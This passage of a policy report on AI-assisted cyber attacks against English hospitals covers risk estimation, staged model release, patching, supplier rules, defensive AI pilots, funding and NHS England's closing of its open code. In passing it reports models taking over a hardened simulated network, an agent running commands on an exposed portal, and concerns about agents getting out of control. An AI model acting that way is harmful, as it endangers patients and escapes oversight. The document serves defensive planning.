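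Printing the percentage would also help preserve the forecast's meaning when others repeat it. techUK changed the NCSC's "highly likely" to "likely", which lowers the probability to between 55% and 75%. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), omits the probability and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

Horne's June forecast about attacks on old technology has appeared with two different probabilities. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) and RUSI reported it as "likely". The government called it "highly likely" in a parliamentary answer on 8 July, according to EconoTimes. The NCSC may have changed its judgement, or somebody may have paraphrased it loosely. PHIA expects analysts to explain any change from an earlier assessment, which would let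 readers tell which of these happened.

### How to measure AI's share

To estimate AI's share of the risk, an assessor has to estimate uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. In January 2024 the NCSC rated uplift in words, from "minimal" to "significant", for three groups of attackers and five kinds of activity. It expected novices to gain most in phishing and similar deception, but "from low base". The starting point matters because a large improvement in a very unskilled attacker may do less harm than a small improvement in a skilled one.

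Numbers make the comparison clearer. The expected number of clinical outages, in which a loss of digital systems interrupts or degrades care, is:

outages a year = attempts × success rate × share of successes that cause an outage

Suppose that without AI, a health service faces 400 serious attempted cyberattacks a year, 2% succeed, and a quarter of those that succeed cause an outage. Suppose also that AI triples the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%. All these figures are invented.

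| | Attempts | Success rate | Share causing an outage | Outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 400 | 2% | 25% | 2 |
| With AI | 1,200 | 3% | 25% | 9 |
| Without AI, better recovery | 400 | 2% | 10% | 0.8 |
| With AI, better recovery | 1,200 | 3% | 10% | 3.6 |

With the original recovery arrangements, AI adds seven of the nine outages a year, or 78%. The share of attacks that involve AI is a different measure. If every attacker used AI, investigators could correctly describe all nine outages as AI-assisted, although two would have happened without it.

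Tripling the attempts alone would add four of the seven extra outages, and raising the success rate alone would add one. The other two happen only when both increase, so they cannot be attributed to either change alone.

Better recovery, such as restoring a laboratory system before the wards run short of results, cuts the outages with AI from 9 to 3.6, but the uplift AI gives attackers still multiplies outages by 4.5. A health service can therefore protect patients from AI-assisted attacks without making AI less useful to attackers.

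The yardstick alone would not show this benefit. If outages happen independently, an average of nine a year gives a 99.99% chance of at least one, and an average of 3.6 gives a 97% chance. Both are "almost certain", even though better recovery has prevented more than half the outages. The assessment should therefore give the expected number as well as the chance of at least one. It should also treat the loss of a shared supplier separately, because the outages it caused would not be independent.

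A single year's results would not show which estimate was right. There would be a 5% chance of five or more outages in a year if the true annual average was two, and a 12% chance of five or fewer if it was nine. A minister who saw five outages in the first year therefore could not safely conclude that the assessment had been too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### Which numbers are known

Nobody has published good English figures for any of these inputs, but some would be much easier to obtain than others.

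| Input | Available evidence | How an assessor could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without AI | Incident reports, which leave out attempts that nobody noticed | Define a serious attempt and count them at a sample of trusts |
| Success rate | Known successes, but no reliable total of attempts | Use the same sample, with independent tests of defences |
| Share causing an outage | Trusts' and suppliers' incident records | Review several years of records by clinical service |
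| Effect of AI on attempts | The rise in reports that Burnham described without giving numbers | Publish monthly counts, with the evidence that AI was involved |
| Effect of AI on success | Tests on simulated networks, mostly without a human comparison | Run the same range with and without AI help |
| Effect of better recovery | Past outages and exercises | Time how long hospitals take to restore a service |

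Even published counts need checking. In June, Horne mentioned about 200 infrastructure incidents. Computer Weekly reported that they occurred between January and May 2026, but they occurred over twelve months, according to EconoTimes, which cites the NCSC's release. An assessor who scaled up the supposed five-month count to a full year would start with about 480 incidents, more than twice the right number.

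The effect of AI on success is probably the weakest input, and an assessor should mark it as a guess.

The assessor should enter guesses into the calculation as ranges. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that each of three inputs is within a factor of two of its central value. Attempts with AI would be between 600 and 2,400 a year, the success rate between 1.5% and 6%, and the share causing an outage between 12.5% and 50%. Multiplying the lowest values gives about one outage a year, and multiplying the highest gives 72.

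That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because an overestimate of one input will often offset an underestimate of another. If the proportional errors also follow a bell curve, the combined 90% range is a factor of 2^√3 (about 3.3) either side of nine, or roughly 3 to 30 outages a year. But the errors may not be independent. A very capable open model could raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, which would make the true range wider.

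A range this wide can still support a decision. If better recovery cut by 60% the share of attacks that cause an outage, it would prevent about two outages a year at the low end and 18 at the high end. An assessor could tell the Treasury that the measure is worth buying if preventing two outages a year would justify its cost, without first settling how much AI helps attackers.

### Published models and their limits

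According to the Cabinet Office, officials assessing malicious risks already weigh attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine these three judgements into one percentage. They show their uncertainty as lines around each point on the risk matrix. But the published method does not give the formula, so an outsider could not recalculate the percentage if attackers' capability doubled.

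The research organisation SaferAI has published a more detailed set of models, designed for AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance of success and the resulting harm, with and without AI. They broke the attacks into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so that the models could allow for AI helping more with some steps than others.

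The researchers then linked these estimates to AI models' scores on two cyber security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts gave estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts to produce further estimates. To combine the uncertainties, they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and calculates the result. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and extended their reach, though how it helped varied by type of attack.

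A health service could adapt this method by adding the steps between a successful intrusion and an injured patient. It would need to know which clinical service stops, how long staff can work without it and whether a neighbouring hospital has room. Adding these steps would probably improve the assessment more than further detail about the attackers' methods.

Anyone deciding how much to spend on backups has to assume something about how often hospitals will need them, whether the likelihood is stated in words or numbers. A published calculation at least lets a trust's finance director replace an assumption that seems wrong. These models can still make guesses look like measurements, and PHIA prefers words to numbers for much the same reason. Officials should therefore give the range wherever they give a central estimate such as "nine outages".

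The link between benchmarks and real attacks is harder to defend, since benchmarks leave out at least as much of a hospital as the simulated networks do. When AI models reach the top score, an assessor can switch to harder tests, but must then ask the experts again what the new scores mean. Estimates from such a risk model deserve low confidence until somebody compares its predictions with actual incidents.

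Language models used as simulated experts learned from much the same text, so ten of them may agree because they share the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with separate experience. Simulated experts are still useful for recalculating estimates quickly when a new AI model appears. Human experts should then check the inputs that changed the result most.

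Attackers also adapt to defences, so if hospitals improve their backups, criminals may steal more data instead. A model based on yearly averages is better suited to ransomware groups, which attack often, than to a state that might act once, during a war. For a state attack, an assessment should describe the scenario, estimate its consequences, and give a probability only with a wide range.

### When the assessment should expire

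A six-month expiry date would be reasonable for the chapters on capability and likelihood. The NCSC waited 15 months between its first two assessments of AI and 18 months before the third. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the last rate AISI measured, it grows about two and a half times in six months and about fourteenfold in 18. Evidence about how long a ward can work without blood results stays current for longer, and could be used for two years unless the hospital changes its systems.

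An assessment needs more than a date, because its estimates may need review within weeks. On 1 December 2026, four weeks after the NCSC published its latest assessment, Peter Haigh responded to the Zero Energy result by writing that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (NCSC). The result did not disprove the forecasts for 2028, but the estimates of attackers' success in a health assessment published in early November would already have needed review.

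PHIA asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their uncertainty. For a health service, these could include:

| Event | What to revise |
|---|---|
| Developers release an open-weight model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range | The number of capable attackers, and the attempts and success rate expected from them |
| A model takes over a simulated network that a competent security team is defending | The protection that monitoring gives |
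| Investigators confirm that an AI agent caused a clinical outage in any country | The success rate and the share of successes that cause an outage |
| An exercise or a real incident shows that recovery takes much longer or shorter than expected | The number and length of outages |
| Trusts halve the time they take to patch exploited flaws | Exposure and the success rate |

For each event, the assessment should name the person who must respond and the deadline. Two weeks might be enough to decide whether the estimates still hold, but a full revision could take longer. In the meantime, the published version should carry a notice listing the judgements under review.

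A trust that is replacing a laboratory system over three years cannot change its plans every time the assessment is revised for a new model, and it does not always need to. If the expected number of outages rises from 9 to 15 but better recovery is still the most useful measure, the trust can continue its project. The revised assessment should therefore show whether the order of priorities has changed, as well as whether the estimates have. Expired versions should remain public, with their dates, so that readers can check the forecasts against what happened.

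## Which protective measures follow, and how to fund them

Saif Abed wanted the assessment to come with "a funded strategy to mitigate the risks", Digital Health News reported. Such a strategy can delay attackers' access to capable models, make attacks less likely to succeed, or reduce the harm to patients when an attack succeeds. A health service has almost no say over who can use a model, but it has much more control over how easily an intruder gets into a hospital's computer systems and how a ward copes without them.

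### Delaying attackers' access to capable models

Developers can temporarily keep a dangerous capability from most attackers by testing a model before release and then releasing it in stages. Anthropic did this with Mythos through Project Glasswing. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes the participants as selected technology companies, security firms and infrastructure maintainers, who were to fix flaws before similar tools became widely available. A hospital benefits indirectly if the company that makes its laboratory software finds a flaw and delivers a patch before criminals have an equivalent model.

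This head start is short. LRQA's *The Defender's Window*, a security company's report on who gets access to such models, makes a "12-18 month case for fundamentals". The AI Security Institute's figures suggest less time, since the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in July. Defenders have also left much of the time unused. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

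The British government is trying to strengthen testing. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced in October that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises a proposed clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

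Such powers could help with a company that wants to do business in Britain, but they would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, accepted that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island".

Staged access can also leave defenders dependent on a few companies. RUSI expects many organisations to rely on frontier firms' tools in the short term, and asks how government and critical infrastructure can avoid that dependence later. Dependence is less of a problem for scanning code, a common task, because many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at it in a government pilot. A hospital supplier outside Glasswing can therefore start with a model that is already on sale. Attackers can use those models too, which limits the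 benefit of holding back the best one.

An assessment should treat staged access as a delay of some months. If a developer restricted a model in 2026, that is not a reason to lower the estimate of the risk in 2028.

### Making attacks less likely to succeed

#### Internet-facing systems and logins

A hospital may have dozens of systems that anyone on the internet can reach, such as the portal where radiologists read scans from home, a scanner maker's maintenance link, or a booking site that one department set up years ago. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to list these systems and then decide whether each needs to be exposed. It considers administrators' login pages, old systems and systems that control physical equipment especially risky.

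Removing a forgotten booking site doesn't add work for clinicians. Putting the radiologists' portal behind a secure gateway adds a step to every session, and an engineer who has to request access may take longer to repair a scanner at night. But restricting access can prevent intrusions. OpenAI's agent could run commands on the Medicare portal's server only because the portal was open to the internet and had a flaw.

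Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a smartcard or a code on a phone, so a stolen password is not enough. It suits the current threat well, because recent AI-assisted attacks have exploited simple weaknesses, including leaked and default passwords. But it can take up a lot of clinical time. If 5,000 staff at a hospital each logged in ten times a day and the extra step took ten seconds, the hospital would lose about 139 hours of work every day.

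NHS England's letter to boards requires multi-factor login only for remote access and for accounts with special privileges, which avoids most of the extra time staff would spend logging in. On a ward, a smartcard that replaces a typed password might even save time.

#### Patching without stopping care

Halving the time a slow hospital takes to patch reduces its exposure by far more than faster attackers increase it. To patch a laboratory server, engineers test the update on a spare machine, agree a time with the laboratory, restart the server and check that results still reach the right patient's record. Wards have to telephone for urgent results during the restart and checks, and much of the delay in patching comes from agreeing when to do this.

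In October 2026 many public bodies had to rush to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. OpenAI's technology had helped to find the flaws, and 32 government services went offline temporarily during the rush, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

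An emergency department's record system cannot be taken offline without warning, unlike a government website, which can close for a day of repairs. Each trust should therefore decide in advance how long each clinical service can stop for an urgent patch and who can approve the stoppage, including overnight. This takes a few meetings and could save days when a patch is urgent.

#### Suppliers

A trust can take all of these measures and still lose access to blood testing because a supplier did not take them. In May 2025 NHS England and the health department issued a charter asking suppliers to keep their systems patched, use multi-factor login, monitor critical systems, keep backups that nobody can alter, and test their recovery plans. Suppliers have been able to sign it since November 2025.

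The charter is voluntary. NHS England's *Implementing proactive cyber risk management* (2026), an open letter to suppliers, announced that from January 2026 NHS bodies may ask suppliers directly about their controls and request evidence, especially where patient care depends on the service. The letter describes this as neither an audit nor "a pass or fail exercise".

That approach will probably get franker answers than an inspection would, and it spares a small company from filling in the same form for 50 trusts. But it gives a trust little power to make a supplier fix a serious problem it has admitted. The trust can threaten to leave at the end of the contract, but the supplier knows that changing laboratory provider takes years.

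#### Using AI to find and fix flaws

The best British evidence on defensive AI comes from a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan their public source code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports that the sessions produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical weaknesses that exposed services to data loss or let an outsider run commands. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

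The teams designed their own methods. One team passed each piece of code through six AI agents in turn, each checking the work of the one before, and a person then verified the results. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had models investigate the findings. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model. The centre concluded that the structure around the model mattered more than the choice of model.

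The £32 excludes staff time, which is the most expensive part. Agents produced possible flaws much faster than staff could check them, and every real flaw still had to go through the usual repair process. A hospital software team with two security specialists could easily end up with more findings than it can use.

The Cabinet Office says that two pilots, including this one, identified and addressed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. But it also calls them "potential" vulnerabilities in the same announcement, and in the first pilot the teams already understood some of the findings and had other protections in place, so the total overstates how many unprotected weaknesses the government fixed. The pilots still found serious weaknesses at little cost, which is a good reason to extend them to the health service.

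An NHS version would be harder to run. Code that departments have already published needs little review before they share it with an AI company, but most of NHS England's code is now closed and needs more. The centre plans a second phase that covers closed systems. Suppliers also own much of the software in hospitals, so a trust may have no right to scan it and no way to fix it.

An AI agent can also disrupt a live system while testing it. NCSC New Zealand recommends giving the AI only the access it needs and preferably using it on a test copy. Hospitals should be required to use a test copy wherever a fault could delay treatment, and the copy should contain no real patient records.

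### Limiting harm when systems fail

#### Paper procedures

When a hospital's computers stop, its staff need printed request forms, a way to label samples by hand, people to carry results, and a recent copy of each patient's medicines. Some hospitals keep a separate computer and printer for this on every ward. A medicine chart printed at six in the morning won't include a drug that a doctor starts at noon, so staff have to practise adding changes by hand.

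Most of the evidence for drills comes from what went wrong in past attacks, such as mislabelled specimens and chemotherapy doses that clinicians reconstructed from memory. Trained staff would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the studies of attacks on hospitals do not measure how many fewer. A trust could find out cheaply by counting the errors in successive drills.

Drills take clinicians away from patients. If 300 staff practised for two hours twice a year, the drills would use 1,200 hours of staff time, worth £48,000 at £40 an hour. Younger staff may never have worked on paper, so the first drill would probably take longer than later ones.

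#### Tested recovery

Backups are useful only if engineers can restore them in the right order, onto machines the attacker has not touched. For a laboratory, they would usually restore the login service and the network first, then the laboratory system, and finally its links to the wards. When engineers test a restore, they often find a missing password or a dependency that nobody had written down.

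On 1 October 2026, the NCSC published guidance on disruptive attacks. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) describes the guidance's stages as an immediate response, recovery to "minimum viable operations", and a longer rebuild. In a laboratory, the minimum might be blood grouping and a short list of urgent tests such as troponin and potassium. Clinicians have to choose that list, because engineers cannot judge which results a patient can wait for.

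Wechsler recommends that every board receive a yearly report on the recovery plans for its critical systems, with evidence that someone has tested them. The report should include how long each test took, because a ward manager who knows only that a backup "works" can't tell whether to expect results tomorrow or next month.

#### Mutual aid and blood stocks

Neighbouring laboratories can take urgent samples, but seldom all of them. If a laboratory handles 5,000 tests a day and its neighbour has room for 500, doctors at both hospitals need to agree beforehand which tenth to send. They also need couriers, labels that both laboratories can read, and a way to return results without the failed system. The neighbour's staff will work longer hours, and its patients may wait longer for routine tests.

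Extra type O blood would help in the first days of an attack like the one on Synnovis, when hospitals could not match blood quickly. But red cells last only 35 days in Britain, so a hospital that uses 20 units of type O a day could hold at most 700 before some expired. In practice it could hold far fewer, because donors are limited and other hospitals need type O too. Synnovis took more than two months to restore testing for some general practices. Extra stock can therefore cover the period until a hospital restores blood matching, and that work should come near the top of its recovery list.

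### Whether the established basics are enough

The NCSC argues that organisations already have the tools and standards they need to defend against conventional and AI-powered attacks, and should use them urgently. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames "tech on the cheap", including systems that organisations keep for "just one more year" after support ends. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre, recommends five familiar steps: exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with old technology, controlling access, and preparing for incidents.

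Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes an open letter in which 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI-orchestrated attacks would spread within months and that existing approaches needed strengthening. Some signatories sell the models that defenders would use. Anthony Young of the security company Bridewell told Infosecurity Magazine that AI was finding flaws faster than many organisations could test and install patches, but he also urged organisations to get basic security right, because so many attacks still exploit simple weaknesses.

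IBTimes UK reports that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses, which supports the NCSC's position. An autonomous defender is of no use to a trust that has default passwords on its remote login until it changes them.

The Zero Energy result, however, shows that models took over a hardened network when no security team was there to respond. If open models reach the same level in 2027, a trust that has basic protections but no security staff on duty at night could still lose control of its systems.

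Much of the disagreement is about speed. Hospitals have long been told to patch quickly, but one that can restart its servers only once a month cannot fix a flaw within hours. To respond that fast, it needs emergency downtime that clinicians have already approved, overnight security staff, and software that can cut off a compromised computer automatically.

Automatic isolation is the hardest of these to use safely in a hospital. Disconnecting the laboratory server by mistake stops test results for every ward, which is far more disruptive than disconnecting one person's office laptop. Clinicians and engineers should agree which machines the software may isolate immediately and which need a duty manager's approval. Equipment that monitors or treats a patient should stay connected until someone at the bedside has made the patient safe.

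The government's planned Cyber Shield, which NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", raises the same question nationally. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, points out that the announcement gives no date for the tools and does not specify how much they may do without a person's approval. The health service should set those limits for clinical systems before it connects any of them to Cyber Shield.

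Most trusts should still put the basics first, because automated defences cannot protect a machine that is missing from the inventory. They should then add night cover and automatic isolation, starting with the services that cannot patch quickly.

### The rules in December 2026

Boards of NHS organisations already face requirements that grow each year. According to Wechsler's letter, the next version of the Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT) will follow version 4.0 of the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework and include directive policies on multi-factor login, urgent alerts and the software that detects attacks on individual computers. Wechsler strongly recommends that each organisation make one executive responsible for cyber security and expects "incremental progress and investment, year on year", but the letter does not offer any money for this.

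The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also put legal duties on suppliers. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill extends the 2018 regulations on essential services to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. A laboratory company that serves several hospitals is an obvious candidate for designation.

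Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that organisations would have to notify regulators within 24 hours of an incident and report in full within 72 hours. The most serious breaches could carry a penalty of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover. Later regulations may also require security terms in contracts, checks on suppliers, and continuity planning.

Unlike the charter, the Bill would let regulators act against a supplier that admits to a problem and doesn't fix it. But hospitals will have to wait. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming" on 1 December, and Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that nobody expects enforcement before 2028. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027, before enforcement is expected to begin,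 so trusts renewing contracts now should write the Bill's main duties into them.

The Bill now also covers AI agents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October that would help the government understand how AI incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, argues in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak. It lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control", but companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

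Ministers also plan to stop hospitals from paying ransoms. Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced in December that a National Security Bill would ban payments by the public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is meant to make attacking these organisations less profitable. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* quotes Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, who was "somewhat cynical" that the ban would stop ransomware attacks unless it were much broader, but thought it could encourage organisations to become more resilient.

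The government already has a policy of not paying ransoms, so the ban may change little for NHS trusts. It could matter more for private suppliers. Companies outside the ban would still be free to pay, and the government has not yet made clear which health suppliers count as critical infrastructure. If a laboratory company could pay and the hospitals it serves could not, criminals would have a reason to attack the laboratory. Any organisation under the ban also needs a recovery process that works, since it would have no other way to get its data back.

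The National Cyber Action Plan, which should contain more detail, is several months late. Martin reports that officials now aim to publish it on 9 December.

### The European Union and the United States

The European Commission published an action plan for hospitals and other health care providers in January 2025. It proposed a support centre for them within ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. It also proposed an early-warning service, help with responding to attacks, and vouchers to help smaller hospitals pay for security. The plan is not a law, and much of it depends on what member states choose to fund.

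Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required companies that sell connected products in the EU to warn the authorities within 24 hours when attackers exploit a flaw in one of those products, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The duty also applies to British and American makers. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and most stand-alone cloud services. It therefore covers a hospital's network equipment, but not its scanners or, usually, its online booking system.

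The US health department took a more prescriptive approach in January 2025, when it proposed changes to the security rule for electronic patient data under HIPAA, the main health privacy law. Health organisations would have to use multi-factor login, separate their networks, patch critical flaws within 15 days, and be able to restore important systems within 72 hours. The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, most of which hospitals would have to fund themselves.

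| | England | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument for hospitals | DSPT, with yearly tightening | Action plan of January 2025, alongside general cyber security law | Proposed HIPAA security rule of January 2025 |
| Deadline for urgent patches | Each organisation sets its own | None in the action plan | 15 days |
| Help with the cost | Central health cyber budget | Proposed vouchers for smaller hospitals | Little |

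It is unclear how far the Commission and member states have carried out the action plan, or whether the US department still intends to complete its rule. An assessor should check both before using either as a benchmark. The American deadlines are useful regardless, because an auditor can check whether a hospital met them. But fifteen days is slow for a flaw that attackers exploit within four days, and a deadline set in law is hard to shorten. England could set an auditable deadline in the DSPT instead, which NHS England can revise every year.

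### Which of the new money is for hospitals

The October 2026 Budget contained large sums for AI security, nearly all for national programmes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the first three sums in the table, and Infosecurity Magazine reports the other two.

| Programme | Sum | What a hospital might get from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Better evidence about models |
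| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Warnings about flaws in its systems |
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Defensive tools, at a date not yet announced |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Help if an AI agent gets out of control |
| AI for public-sector cyber defences | £24m | Possibly a share |

The two headline totals overlap, so adding them would count most of the money twice. Stan's £130 million covers Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre. Professional Security's *Budget comments* gives £154 million for cyber defences, which is probably the same £130 million plus the £24 million for the public sector. Martin says the £120 million for the institute is spread over four years.

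These programmes could be good value for the health service, because a national centre can find a flaw once and warn every trust, which is much cheaper than having each trust search for it. But none of the five sums is set aside for hospitals, and trusts must still pay engineers to install the patches at night. If the NERV Centre works well, trusts will have more urgent repairs to make with the same staff.

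Health has its own cyber budget, £75 million in 2025/26. Divided equally among England's 209 hospital and other secondary care bodies, that would be about £360,000 each, with nothing left for general practice, social care or national monitoring. MiP reports that NHS England prioritised bids for cyber security projects this year and is auditing vulnerable assets, but does not give the bids' total value. A strategy for the health service should include that total and separate what trusts receive from what national bodies spend on their behalf.

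The government is offering micro, small and medium-sized businesses a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials, a certificate in basic security, cutting the price to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. Many general practices and care homes are businesses of that size, so they may benefit. However, the repairs a practice needs to make before it passes may be expensive.

### Ranking measures by harm avoided per pound

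Suppose a regional laboratory has a 10% chance each year of a cyber attack that stops it for 30 days, so it loses three days a year on average. All the figures in this example are invented. A trust is considering four measures.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Days avoided a year | Days avoided per £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper drills and a neighbour for urgent samples | £60,000 | Each lost day does 40% less harm | 1.2 | 20 |
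| Tested recovery | £100,000 | Outage lasts 15 days instead of 30 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Separate laboratory network | £200,000 | Chance falls from 10% to 5% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Night staff for faster patching | £300,000 | Chance falls from 10% to 6% | 1.2 | 4 |

The first measure does not shorten the outage, so the table expresses its reduction in harm as equivalent days. It costs £48,000 in staff time for drills and £12,000 for couriers.

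Each measure acts only on the harm that the others leave, so the trust cannot add up their separate benefits. Adding them for the first three measures would give 4.2 days avoided, which is more than the laboratory's expected loss of 3 days. Together, the three measures reduce that loss to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.45 days, for £360,000 a year.

The ranking also depends on how much of the hospital each measure protects. Faster patching comes last because the table counts only the benefit to the laboratory. If the same night staff protected four equally important services, they would avoid 4.8 days a year, or 16 per £1 million, and patching would rank second. An assessor who ranked measures one department at a time would therefore undervalue measures that departments share.

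An attack on many hospitals at once would change the ranking again. If half the benefit of the first measure comes from the neighbouring laboratory, and the same attack stops that laboratory, the measure's value falls from 20 to 10 days per £1 million and tested recovery ranks above it. The assessment should rank the measures under both conditions and favour those that do well in both.

If AI simply tripled the number of successful attacks, every figure in the last column would triple and the order would stay the same. The case for spending would be stronger, but the trust would still start with the same measure.

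Lost days are only a rough measure of harm. A day without a laboratory matters more at a rural hospital an hour from the next one than at a hospital in central London, so a national ranking should weight each day by the number of patients who cannot safely wait or travel. Otherwise the money would tend to go to large city hospitals, where each pound protects the most tests.

The money a measure would save can be a useful second test. The government estimated that the Synnovis attack cost £32.7 million, according to Mondaq. If a group of hospitals had a 10% chance each year of an attack on that scale, halving the chance would save about £1.6 million a year on average. A measure that did this for less than £1.6 million a year would pay for itself, even without counting the harm to patients.

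### What makes a strategy funded

A measure is funded if someone is responsible for it, has the money to do it, must finish by a set date, and will be judged by a result that others can check. Several current British measures lack at least one of these.

| Measure | Owner | Sum | Date | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERV Centre | NCSC | £70m | None announced for the tools | None announced |
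| NHS England's requirements for boards | Each board | None attached | Yearly, to 2030 | DSPT status |
| Supplier charter | Suppliers and the NHS bodies that hold contracts | None attached | None | None; there is no pass or fail |
| NHS England's target for cyber risk | NHS England | None attached | 2030 | A score of 16 out of 25 |

The requirements for boards are the closest to complete, but a board with no spare money can meet them only by cutting something else. That may be the right choice, but the strategy should list what the board will cut. The 2030 target is numerical, but a single overall score cannot show which spending worked.

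For the regional laboratory, a funded measure might read: "The trust's chief operating officer will spend £100,000 a year from April 2027 on laboratory recovery. By 31 March 2028, in an unannounced recovery test, the laboratory will restore blood grouping within 24 hours and 20 urgent tests within 72 hours." The trust has to fund this every year because a recovery plan goes out of date whenever the hospital changes its systems. The trust should also decide beforehand what follows a failed recovery test, such as a repeat within three months and a report to NHS England, so that the board cannot record the measure as complete just because it spent the money.

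## What to publish and what to withhold

NHS England's first known countermeasure against models like Mythos was to restrict public access to its code. Its developers had published much of their work on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that other organisations could reuse it. On 29 April 2026 they received an internal rule, SDLC-8, that made every repository (a project's store of code and its past versions) private by default. Terence Eden's *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) made the rule public. Eden had been head of open technology at NHSX, a former digital unit of the health service, and had helped write the policies that the rule reversed.

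The stated reason was that public code can reveal design decisions and configuration details, which AI models can now analyse in bulk. According to the text Eden published, teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, and NHS England would make public repositories private on 11 May. After that, a repository could be public only if there was an "explicit and exceptional need" and an internal Engineering Board had approved it.

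The reason for the rule is less clear. HSJ's *NHSE locks down 'open source' code over Mythos AI fears* reports that researchers had found Mythos could expose "pretty severe" flaws in commonly used software. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) describes flaws that participants in Project Glasswing had reported to NHS England. Closing repositories might slow someone looking for flaws in the NHS's own code, but it can't hide flaws in common software that anyone can download elsewhere.

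NHS England may have had doubts about open source before Mythos. In December 2025 it removed its open source policy pages and called this a routine clean-up. A source working with the organisation instead cited security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain open source software, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*.

An open letter published on 1 May asked NHS England to keep its code open. Eden reported in a second post that it had more than 2,000 signatures by the middle of the month. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for open code, objected in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that attackers can study a running service without its source code, and that closing a repository does not remove existing copies. Eden had helped to back up every NHS repository, and Hackaday's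 *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) describes a volunteer's archive of withdrawn government code.

NHS England called the restriction temporary, but Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found no sign by 23 November that NHS England had changed course. About a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, at least 152 of them since the beginning of September. They included code for vaccination and screening, primary care and health statistics. The counts are approximate, since estimates for mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. On Näder's figures, about two-thirds of the repositories remained public six months after a rule meant to close nearly all of them. NHS England does not appear to have published the number of exemptions or a date for reviewing the rule.

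### The government's test for closing code

On 14 May, three days after the switch, the Government Digital Service and the science and technology department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance does not name NHS England, but it advises departments against making code private by default. Code should stay open, with closure as a narrow exception. A team that wants to close some code should first write a short threat model that answers three questions:

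- Who is the attacker?
- What does publication add to what the attacker already has?
- What is the realistic path to harm?

The exception should cover as little code as possible and last for a limited time, and the team should have to get it approved again at intervals.

A system must also meet a minimum standard before its team can use the exception. The code needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and agreed deadlines for fixing serious ones. The repository must contain no passwords or keys. A team that can't meet the standard should get more staff or retire the system. The standard should come first because a private repository does not protect a service that stays online with unrepaired flaws.

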